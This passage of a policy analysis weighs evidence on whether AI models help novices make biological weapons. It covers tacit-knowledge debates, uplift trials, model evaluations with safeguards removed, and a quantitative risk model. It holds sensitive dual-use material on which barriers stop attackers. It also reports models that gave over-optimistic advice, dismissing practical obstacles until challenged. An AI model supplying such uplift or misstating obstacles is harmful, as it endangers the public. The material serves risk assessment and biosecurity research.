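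Even an agency's files would be incomplete, but statisticians can estimate how many people are missing from two incomplete lists. Suppose an agency knows of 20 people who want such a weapon, AI companies have independently identified 30 from their users' requests, and six names are on both lists. The companies have then found six of the agency's 20, or 30 per cent. If they have found the same share of everyone who wants such a weapon, their 30 names imply a total of about 100. The method works only if being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. In practice, careless people who talk openly would probably be on both lists, while careful people who tell nobody and ask a chatbot only innocent-looking questions would be on neither, so the estimate would probably be too low.

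## Do would-be attackers lack information, or skill, materials and patience?

Many people who gave up on making a weapon would probably say they couldn't work out how to make it. That could mean four things. They might not know a basic fact, or they might know the facts but have no protocol, meaning written step-by-step instructions. They might follow a good protocol, fail, and lack the judgement to see what went wrong. Or they might understand everything but lack the manual technique. The dispute over tacit knowledge is about judgement and technique, since a chatbot can obviously supply facts and protocols.

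Besides knowledge, an attacker needs money, materials, a place to work, secrecy, time and colleagues. Knowledge can't replace these, but it can reduce how much of each a person needs, since a skilled worker wastes less material and finishes sooner.

### Why good instructions may not be enough

The best evidence that instructions are not enough comes from the Soviet weapons programme. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to produce the weapon, and its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the protocol to the plant's equipment, people and surroundings took three additional years of experiments,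 and the resulting weapon differed from the original. A Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site. These were professionals with state support, so an amateur with the same documents would presumably have done worse.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says analysts mistakenly assessed biological weapons the way they assess nuclear ones, by looking at access to materials and technology. Biological equipment has peaceful uses and anyone can buy it, so they concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make.

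Know-how can also fade. Kathleen Vogel's *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006) examines the threat from former weapons scientists at a Kazakh facility after the Soviet collapse, and argues that governments needed ways to measure how the scientists' tacit knowledge eroded over time. If such knowledge does erode, a count of people able to make these weapons should leave out those who trained long ago and no longer practise.

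Righetti also cites Vogel's finding that Soviet laboratories deliberately kept information about anthrax weapons from one another, probably because they were competing. If that happened at Stepnogorsk, some of what the staff lacked was ordinary information that others had withheld. But to an outsider, a skill that nobody has written down can also look like a secret, a mistake or a fraud. According to Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), scientists in Moscow reported measurements of sapphire's quality with a precision that others thought impossible. Laboratories in the United States and Britain could not reproduce them, and mistrust grew.

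Olvera argues from everyday laboratory work that biologists learn by apprenticeship, more like plumbers or surgeons than like other scientists. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before they can properly use a pipette, the tool that measures and moves small amounts of liquid. A single stray bacterium can take over a culture within hours. Someone working alone in a garage might take weeks to understand why the cultures kept dying, or might never find out.

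### Why the necessary skills may be ordinary

Official reviews have been less reassuring. In a 2018 report quoted by Righetti, the US National Academies judged that a person with "relatively common" laboratory skills could produce many known viruses, although making and testing a fully dangerous one might be harder. In 2015 a World Health Organization working group said that a skilled technician, or undergraduates who worked with viruses, could recreate even a virus that specialists rank among the most difficult. Both reviews describe people with some laboratory training, so they don't show that a novice could do it.

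Methods have also become simpler. Many of the studies behind the tacit-knowledge argument concern programmes of the 1980s and 1990s. Commercial kits and devices now do some jobs in minutes that used to be elaborate, and video tutorials demonstrate many techniques. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, accept that communications technology has partly eroded the need for tacit knowledge, but warn that ignoring the need that remains distorts people's view of the threat. They point out that video editors include only what they think necessary, because a complete recording would be boring.

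Jia and colleagues argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard. They rank laboratory skills by how long it takes to learn them:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
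| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but say the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. Very large numbers of people have those skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

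These numbers show that people can learn the skills, but most of them had teachers, classmates and working laboratories, and could openly ask for help. Someone hiding a weapons project has much less of this. The claim about the simplest route is also hard for outsiders to check, because a full demonstration would amount to instructions. The simplest way to do some harm with biology may not be able to start an epidemic.

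Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. Their main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for his 2011 attack. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, he had no real scientific training but learned difficult chemical procedures from the internet, chose between alternatives and repeatedly solved problems that his instructions did not cover. Brent and McKelvey consider this work more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require.

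Breivik's case shows that a patient amateur can sometimes teach himself what a professional learns from colleagues. It is better evidence about chemical weapons than biological ones, because trace contamination rarely matters in chemistry, whereas a living contaminant multiplies. It is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how many equally determined people failed.

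### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of this dispute is about what "tacit" means. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reserves the word mainly for know-how that people cannot put into words, and objects when analysts reduce it to tips that a better manual could include. Brent and McKelvey use a similar definition but reach the opposite conclusion. They think a technical project breaks down into separate capabilities, and that a model can put useful guidance on each into words. Others use "tacit" for any laboratory know-how. Two people watching a chatbot solve a problem could therefore disagree about whether the knowledge it supplied was tacit.

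Researchers distinguish between kinds of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge is judgement that somebody could write down, or already has, but is hard to find. "Somatic" knowledge is in the body, like muscle memory, and "communal" knowledge belongs to a team.

Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, thinks much of the expertise that virologists call tacit may be the weak kind. He told Transformer that he and his team were shocked when an AI model outscored most expert virologists on a test of practical problem-solving. He explained that people are "unable to hold all these disparate pieces of information" in their heads without years of experience to connect them, whereas a model can. If he is right, the model has assembled scattered explicit knowledge, and a would-be attacker who seemed to need a mentor may partly have needed that knowledge in one place. His explanation doesn't cover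 somatic knowledge, and a model that has assembled the explicit knowledge can still give bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that models in a 2025 trial often gave beginners the wrong advice.

Even if everybody used the same definitions, they would still disagree about, among other things, how quickly beginners acquire manual technique. Olvera's 50 attempts are hard to reconcile with a study that Righetti cites, in which 77 to 90 per cent of first-year science students could pipette adequately at the first attempt after graduate students had taught them. In another study, people with little laboratory experience made pipetting errors about once in 4,000 times, compared with once in 8,000 for experienced people. Olvera may be thinking of more delicate materials, and the students had teachers, but these results suggest that clumsiness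 is not the main obstacle.

It matters more whether beginners can recover from their mistakes. Righetti gives the example of a procedure with 100 routine actions. An expert who gets 2 per cent of actions wrong would complete all 100 without an error 13 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). A beginner who gets 8 per cent wrong would do so only 0.02 per cent of the time (0.92¹⁰⁰). But if the beginner noticed each mistake at once and repeated the action, they would need about nine extra actions to finish.

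Real work falls somewhere between these two cases. Jia and colleagues say that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. Righetti points out that somebody trying to make a virus might discover only at the end that an early choice was wrong. A beginner would then have to notice the failure, find its cause and know what to change. So judgement is probably a bigger barrier than technique, and how often a beginner would meet an undocumented failure matters most. Specialists' impressions vary widely. One virologist Righetti quotes spent half a doctorate trying to get a single virus to work, while others told Righetti that some beginners learn very fast.

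The two sides also disagree about how much of a weapons programme an attacker has to reproduce. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that turning a biological agent into a weapon means producing it in quantity, keeping it stable and spreading it, each of which takes different expertise. Contamination ruined batches in both the American and the Soviet programmes.

This argument is persuasive for anthrax, which an attacker must produce in quantity to kill many people. It is less persuasive for a contagious agent, which multiplies by itself after release. Some of Righetti's experts thought spreading a contagious agent would still be difficult, but others strongly disagreed. The history of state programmes is therefore least reassuring about contagious weapons, which could kill the most people.

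### What advice cannot provide

Righetti estimates that the equipment for making a virus costs $10,000 to $100,000. He assumes that about 30 per cent of people without a science degree could afford it, compared with about 60 per cent of biologists with doctorates. Many of his interviewees thought that obtaining materials and premises and keeping the work secret would be significantly easier than the laboratory work. They also said that lone attackers are often incompetent and make practical mistakes.

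Several moderate obstacles can together stop most attempts. As a rough check, Righetti treats getting the DNA, getting everything else, avoiding the police and releasing the agent as four separate tasks, each with a 30 per cent chance of failure. Only 24 per cent of attempts would get through all four (0.7⁴). His final estimates are that about two-thirds of the able PhDs, and about a third of the other able people, would overcome the practical obstacles. These are higher because people who succeed in a laboratory are probably more capable than average.

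A secret programme needs more knowledge and skill when materials are hard to get. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that export controls force such a programme to buy from many sources, and the items it gets may not work well together, so it has to do more research to make them work.

The need for secrecy also limits learning. A person who asks a professional for help risks being reported to the police, one of the practical dangers Righetti lists. A chatbot spares them from asking a professional, but the company that runs it may be able to read the conversation.

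Someone who relies on an automated laboratory also needs less technique but has to get a request past its operators. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in plain language into experiments with DNA. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed several breakdowns, and the demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise easier to transfer.

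Most of the reasons Olvera gives for the rarity of biological attacks would still apply if attackers had much better instructions. Some, such as the difficulty of aiming a virus and the lower cost of other weapons, deter people from trying, so they reduce the number of willing people rather than the share who succeed. Another, lack of access to a suitable laboratory, is a practical obstacle. Only the difficulty of the work concerns knowledge.

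### How long people keep trying

Many beginners could probably learn the necessary skills if they kept trying long enough, so Righetti estimates how many would keep trying. He starts with people who put in at least one month of effort on a biological weapon, and assumes that half of those still trying quit each time the total time doubles. Roughly 1/t of them would then last t months.

| Time spent | Share still trying | 90% interval |
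|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | |
| 3 months | 32% | 20–60% |
| 6 months | 16% | 7–40% |
| 12 months | 8% | 2–30% |
| 24 months | 4% | 1–20% |

There is no direct evidence for this curve. Righetti based it on past plots, how much preparation lone terrorists did, and a survey of biosecurity experts and forecasters. He then checked it against how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions. Of 13 plots involving chemical, biological or similar weapons, at least 23 per cent lasted a year, nearly three times the share on his curve. Plotters who gave up after a few weeks rarely appear in such records, which makes terrorists look more patient than they are. But some of these plots ended in arrest, and those plotters might have continued for longer.

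Survey respondents also estimated a science graduate's chance of making a virus. The median estimate was 0.8 per cent after three months, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after twelve. Righetti calculates that 85 per cent of expected successes come from graduates who keep trying for at least six months, and 63 per cent from those who keep trying for at least a year. One synthetic biologist told him that most people would need nine to twelve months to learn the skills, and by then about nine in ten would have quit.

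An AI system that helped only the most persistent people would therefore not help most of those who start. The next table combines Righetti's curve with the survey's median answers for 10,000 science graduates who each put in at least a month. It assumes that nobody succeeds with less than three months' worth of progress and that the chance of success stops rising at 7 per cent.

| Effect of AI | Graduates who succeed | Compared with no AI |
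|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | |
| Doubles the chances of those who last a year | 153 | 1.6 times |
| Halves the time needed | 196 | 2 times |
| Fits a year's progress into three months | 372 | 3.8 times |
| Fits a year's progress into one month | 700 | 7.2 times |

Speed has a large effect because so many people give up early. Righetti therefore concludes that AI could greatly raise the overall success rate only if it helped people who stop after three to six months, which he considers a fairly demanding standard. Even the success rate in the last row is below the 11 per cent in his main AI scenario. To reach 11 per cent, AI would have to make beginners faster and also better than a year's work makes them now.

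The number of successes AI adds depends little on how patient people are. Without AI, about 257 of the 10,000 graduates would succeed at the patient end of Righetti's range, and only 39 at the impatient end. If AI fits a year's progress into three months, it adds about 250 successes in both cases, and 275 on his central curve. Impatient people rarely succeed now, so there are more of them whom AI could help. The survey's success rates are a much larger source of uncertainty, since individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

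Righetti gives everybody the same curve, although he suspects that people who expect to succeed would try for longer. Good advice might also keep people from quitting. If AI made people more patient but no faster at working or learning, moving them from Righetti's central curve to the patient end of his range, successes would rise from 97 to 257. A trial that fixes in advance how long its volunteers work cannot measure that effect.

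## Does AI supply the missing knowledge?

Several research groups have tried to measure how far AI raises a beginner's chances, the change from k₀ to k₁ in the formula. In an early study for RAND, published in January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams play attackers and plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot from 2023. Expert graders found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. The chatbots sometimes refused to help and were far weaker than today's, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

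### What a written test measures

Götting's team at SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025, and a model's performance on it surprised them. Its questions describe practical problems in a virology laboratory, and the respondent must pick every correct statement from a list. Expert virologists, answering questions in their own specialities, averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the experts, according to a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026).

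More recent models score higher, though the latest ones are close together. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes how the company tested the model, Anthropic reports a score of 58 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Mythos 5 and 55 per cent for Opus 5. As METR points out, companies could once use biology tests to help rule out danger, because models did worse than experts. If a model beats the experts, its score doesn't show whether it is dangerous.

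One reason, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains, is that the test covers knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Whoever wrote each question had already noticed that something was wrong, picked out the details that mattered and described them in the right terms. A beginner looking at a dish of dying cells may not know what to mention. Most questions also come with an image, which a beginner would have to take in real life.

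Written tests also rarely measure whether someone can choose the next experiment. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to the point where the scientists had to make that choice, then compared the agents' choices with the scientists'. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the scoring criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the knowledge. A beginner, unlike an expert, probably couldn't supply that hint. But the tasks came from drug discovery and genomics, where nobody knows the answer in advance, and someone repeating published work has fewer such decisions to make. The laboratory's choice is also not always the only good one.

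OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks with raw data, because tests built from the charts and images in scientific papers can miss how ambiguous everyday results are.

### Beginners with a chatbot, on paper

Novices do much better on written biology tasks when they have AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer computer-based tasks, usually one each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts using the internet on three of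 the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

The models often did better alone than the novices using them. The novices therefore didn't get the full benefit of the models' advice, even on tasks that only required a written answer.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), draws on two years of the institute's tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. That ratio isn't enough to estimate marginal risk without the underlying percentages. The institute also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help. How much of that success is due to AI depends on how many would have succeeded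 without it. In the largest trial to date, more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at one supposedly hard task.

### The Active Site trial

Laboratory trials are rare because they are slow and hard to organise. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a small protein, using either an AI reasoning model or only the internet. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with only ten participants, the pilot could have detected only a very large effect.

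Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a trial fifteen times as large, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they were new to the laboratory but mostly not to science. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Righetti was one of the two senior authors, and the Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders.

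Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, about a month of full-time work. The AI group used the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen questions about dangerous biology. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they wanted. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials in the stock list they needed.

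The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The study also included a preliminary test of measuring small volumes and a separate task of measuring genetic material. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had access to AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
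|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62; P = 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Success at a "typical" task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. On the main measure, four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. Nine successes are very few to draw a conclusion from, and the interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to making it 2.6 times as high.

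A calculation from the same counts puts the success rate with AI between about 10 percentage points lower and 7 points higher than without it. That rules out the 18-point rise in the invented starting case, at least for these models and this amount of time. It does not rule out a 7-point rise, which would double the success rate and add 0.7 successful attacks a decade if ten people tried, as in the starting case. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* fairly describes the result as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect".

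Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. Fewer did, so the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Experts and superforecasters also overestimated how many would finish, predicting 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

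The other results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The estimate of 1.42 for a typical task combines the evidence from all five tasks, but they chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The significant result for regular attenders is one of many comparisons, a few of which will look significant by chance.

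The trial is also relevant to the dispute over tacit knowledge. Specialists had expected novices to struggle to grow cells without a mentor, because the work requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may learn such techniques better by watching than by reading, so they could already pick up a fair amount of hands-on skill before chatbots.

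Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Over the weeks, they came to think AI was less helpful than they had first believed, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. That would make sense if beginners accounted for about a quarter of the risk today, since 5 × 0.25 + 0.75 = 2.

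### Bad technique or bad advice?

Some people took the trial as proof that a chatbot cannot replace hands-on experience. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The completion rates fit both explanations, but the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models help distinguish them.

Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, published a reanalysis of these records in November 2026. They focused on assembling DNA, the one task that fewer people finished with AI than without it. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way to join them. This step is done on a computer, where a language model ought to be most useful.

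According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials were working from a plan that could have succeeded. Another 27 used the wrong pieces in their final attempt, and four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials and 12 had succeeded, so it looked as if the other 44 had known what to do and failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, with the right ones among them. The 12 who succeeded are 21 per cent of the 56 who requested the right materials, but 41 per cent of the 29 who had a workable plan.

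The models often gave wrong advice and did badly on poorly worded questions, the kind beginners ask. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes.

This affects how far the trial's result applies to later models. The result would still apply in 2026 if people had failed mainly because written advice can't teach technique, since a better plan would not have helped them. But about half of the people who requested materials for this task never tried a workable plan. The trial is still good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not help much, but it is weak evidence that written advice cannot help, because so many participants did not have correct advice to follow.

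The reanalysis doesn't show how many more people would have succeeded with better advice. The 29 people with a workable plan may have been the more capable ones, and some of the other 31 would have failed even with one. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished the task instead of 12. That figure is optimistic and covers only one of three tasks, and participants had to pass all three to count as a success on the main measure. The researchers tested the newer models' advice but didn't test whether new beginners could follow it.

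Mak, one of the authors, also co-wrote the SecureBio article that called the tacit-knowledge barrier a myth, so the team's search for another explanation is unsurprising. But the recount depends on what participants wrote in their notebooks at the time, so the team's opinions could influence it less than they could influence a general judgement about skill.

### What is known about the models of 2026

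Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models comparable in size to Active Site's. That trial took four people more than a year to set up and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used for each new model are still informative. The evidence on the newest models consists mostly of written tests, exercises on paper and experts' ratings.

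Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with a version of Mythos 5.1 that had its safeguards removed, and then to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, no better than a textbook or a simple web search. Nobody thought it comparable to a world-leading expert. With only three chemists and such wide disagreement, these ratings tell us very little about chemical weapons, and there are no laboratory trials for chemistry like those for biology.

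The company's testers also found that the model's answers were too optimistic. The answers dismissed practical obstacles until users challenged them, and some of the figures were guesses. Users who knew how to question the recommendations caught more of the errors, while others carried them into their plans. A group of Anthropic's science fellows used the model to design a harmful agent, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said they had needed their own expertise to get useful answers.

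Those findings suggest that some of the trouble in the Active Site trial remains. Models may have stopped making the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues studied, but they may still make others that a beginner would miss.

Anthropic's next model did somewhat better, but this doubt remains. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November system card, which describes teams working for 16 hours on two scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most participants, 13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished in time without the model. They may be right, but nobody in the exercise tried to do the work without it, and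 in the Active Site trial the participants without AI were the most impressed by its potential.

Anthropic has nevertheless become more worried overall. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August it wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user "significant uplift". These judgements combine many kinds of evidence, including results that outsiders can't fully check. They concern what a model could do for someone capable of using it, so they don't contradict a trial in which beginners with older models got little benefit. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and to have independent assessors judge the risk.

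### People who already have some training

The Active Site trial excluded people with more than two weeks' experience, and most of Anthropic's testers were specialists. Laboratory technicians, biology graduates with a year of practical work, and scientists with doctorates in neighbouring fields fall between these two groups. They need less help than novices and can better tell when a model is wrong. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of how much AI helps them.

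The closest evidence comes from a test of written plans. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to plan a difficult virology task, some using only the internet and others using AI as well. According to *Section 2*, an online extract from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, average scores ranged from 0.27 without AI to 0.68 with the most capable version of the assistant. Plans written with Mythos Preview still had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the older Opus 4.6. People with this much training could probably fix some of those failures once they began work, but the test didn't measure how many because it ended with the written plans.

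Anthropic also ran an exercise in which teams worked on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled at using AI. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team of non-specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that AI had largely closed the gap in expertise. Five teams are too few to establish this, but if it is right, biologists from other fields could be among the people who gain most from AI.

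Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped, but they could check this only for growing cells, and hardly anyone in the trial had much experience. Anthropic, in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, is also uncertain how far the model could speed up people with existing expertise, though it judges the help to people who lack the ability to make weapons to be limited.

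This gap could matter as much as the uncertainty about beginners. Suppose AI raised the share of people able to make a virus from 20 to 40 per cent among Righetti's 150,000 biologists with doctorates. At his rate of 0.3 attempts per million people a year, the 30,000 newly able biologists would make about one extra attempt every 110 years. Raising the share from 1 to 2 per cent among his 20 million science graduates would make 200,000 more people able, but at his lower rate for graduates they would make about one extra attempt every 170 years. The trials so far could easily miss a one-point change among graduates, and none has tested for a twenty-point change among biologists doing lab work.

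Such trials would be harder to run. METR notes that teams of experts are harder to recruit than teams of novices, and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Testing technicians on established methods would avoid the problem of defining success, and the harmless tasks that Active Site used would also suit them.

### What volunteers cannot show

The participants in these trials did not want to hurt anyone. Active Site paid its volunteers by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and 84 per cent of them attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Righetti's curve implies that would-be attackers would be less persistent than these volunteers.

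Active Site also gave participants a laboratory and materials, and they did not have to hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one project. Succeeding in the trial, with or without AI, is therefore much easier than making a weapon.

In other respects the volunteers were worse off than an attacker might be. They could not study at home, ask anyone for advice or continue after the eighth week. A determined person could spend a year learning to use one model well, or wait for a better one. METR says nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. The answer may differ between attackers. An impatient person without a laboratory has little in common with these volunteers, while a patient one who works in a laboratory may do better than any of them.

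The volunteers also had reliable feedback. They could send in DNA samples and get results within a day, and staff measured whether each product met the standard. An attacker would have to find out alone whether a product worked. They would also have to accept the answer, which Aum's leaders were unwilling to do.

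## What do the quantitative models estimate?

Turning a laboratory trial's result into a yearly risk requires estimating everything the trial leaves out. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) pointed out that nobody had offered a detailed model of how access to biological information raises risk at every step from planning an attack to causing harm. Righetti tried to build one in 2025. His model covers only a lone actor who makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

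### How Righetti's model works

Righetti multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = people with enough money × share who would succeed in a laboratory × share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles × intent rate × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

The first three give the number of able people, and the intent rate converts that number into releases per year. He estimates these four separately for biologists with doctorates, science graduates and everyone else, but uses the same last two for all three groups.

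He estimates the chance that a release becomes an epidemic by multiplying a 40 per cent chance that some virus in the scientific literature could start one today, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker identifies that virus, and an 80 per cent chance that it then causes an epidemic once released. The result is 16 per cent, which he rounds to 20, with an interval of 10 to 40.

For deaths, he uses an average of 2.5 million, with an interval from 100,000 to 10 million. This average is about eight times the 300,000 he quotes elsewhere for past epidemics. Such averages depend heavily on a few enormous epidemics. Most of the estimates he compares lie between 1 million and 4.5 million, but they fall to between 400,000 and 1.1 million without the epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

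His main AI scenario assumes that AI has passed two tests. In the first, 100 people with science degrees get three months, a basic laboratory and $100,000 to produce a virus. Those using the newest AI must succeed 10 percentage points more often than those using the internet and AI from about 2023. In the second, graduates write attack plans with AI's help and specialists grade them. The plans must average 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". Teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 in RAND's early study. Models from mid-2025 evidently fell well short of passing the first test, since the Active Site trial found a gain of at most about 7 points on easier, separate tasks.

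The table shows how passing both tests changes the inputs.

| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Would succeed in a laboratory | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Intent rate per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

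The share who overcome practical obstacles stays the same, even though the second test is about planning. Righetti reasons that two effects roughly cancel. The few graduates who can make a virus today are unusually capable, so they would also be good at overcoming practical obstacles. The people AI adds would be more ordinary and would do worse, but AI would help them plan. If AI helped only in the laboratory, their success rate would presumably fall.

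To get his results, Righetti ran the model 100,000 times, each time drawing the inputs at random from their ranges.

| Result | Baseline (90% interval) | With AI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Able people | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15 to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

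The number of people with the ability rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only sevenfold, because most of those who gain the ability belong to groups in which a smaller share of people intend an attack. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a US government figure of roughly $8.75 million per life. In a further scenario where AI also helps to identify a more dangerous virus, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly more, to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths reach about 52,000.

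The headline death figures are medians, so half of the simulated results are higher and half are lower. The mean is the better figure for comparing expected deaths with the cost of a safeguard, because it gives the few very bad results their full weight. If the results follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for quantities with a long upper tail, the intervals in the table imply means about four times as high as the medians. The means would then be roughly 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 with AI, so AI would add about 50,000 a year instead of 12,000.

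### Checking the arithmetic

Multiplying the point values in the input table is a simple check on the simulation. The summary of Righetti's report labels the practical row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the body uses the same numbers as success rates. Only the second reading fits his view that PhDs would find these obstacles easier.

| Successful releases per century | Baseline | With AI | With AI, if intent does not rise |
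|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 0.60 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Science graduates | 0.20 | 4.36 | 2.18 |
| Everybody else | 0.07 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| Total | 0.87 | 6.88 | 4.04 |
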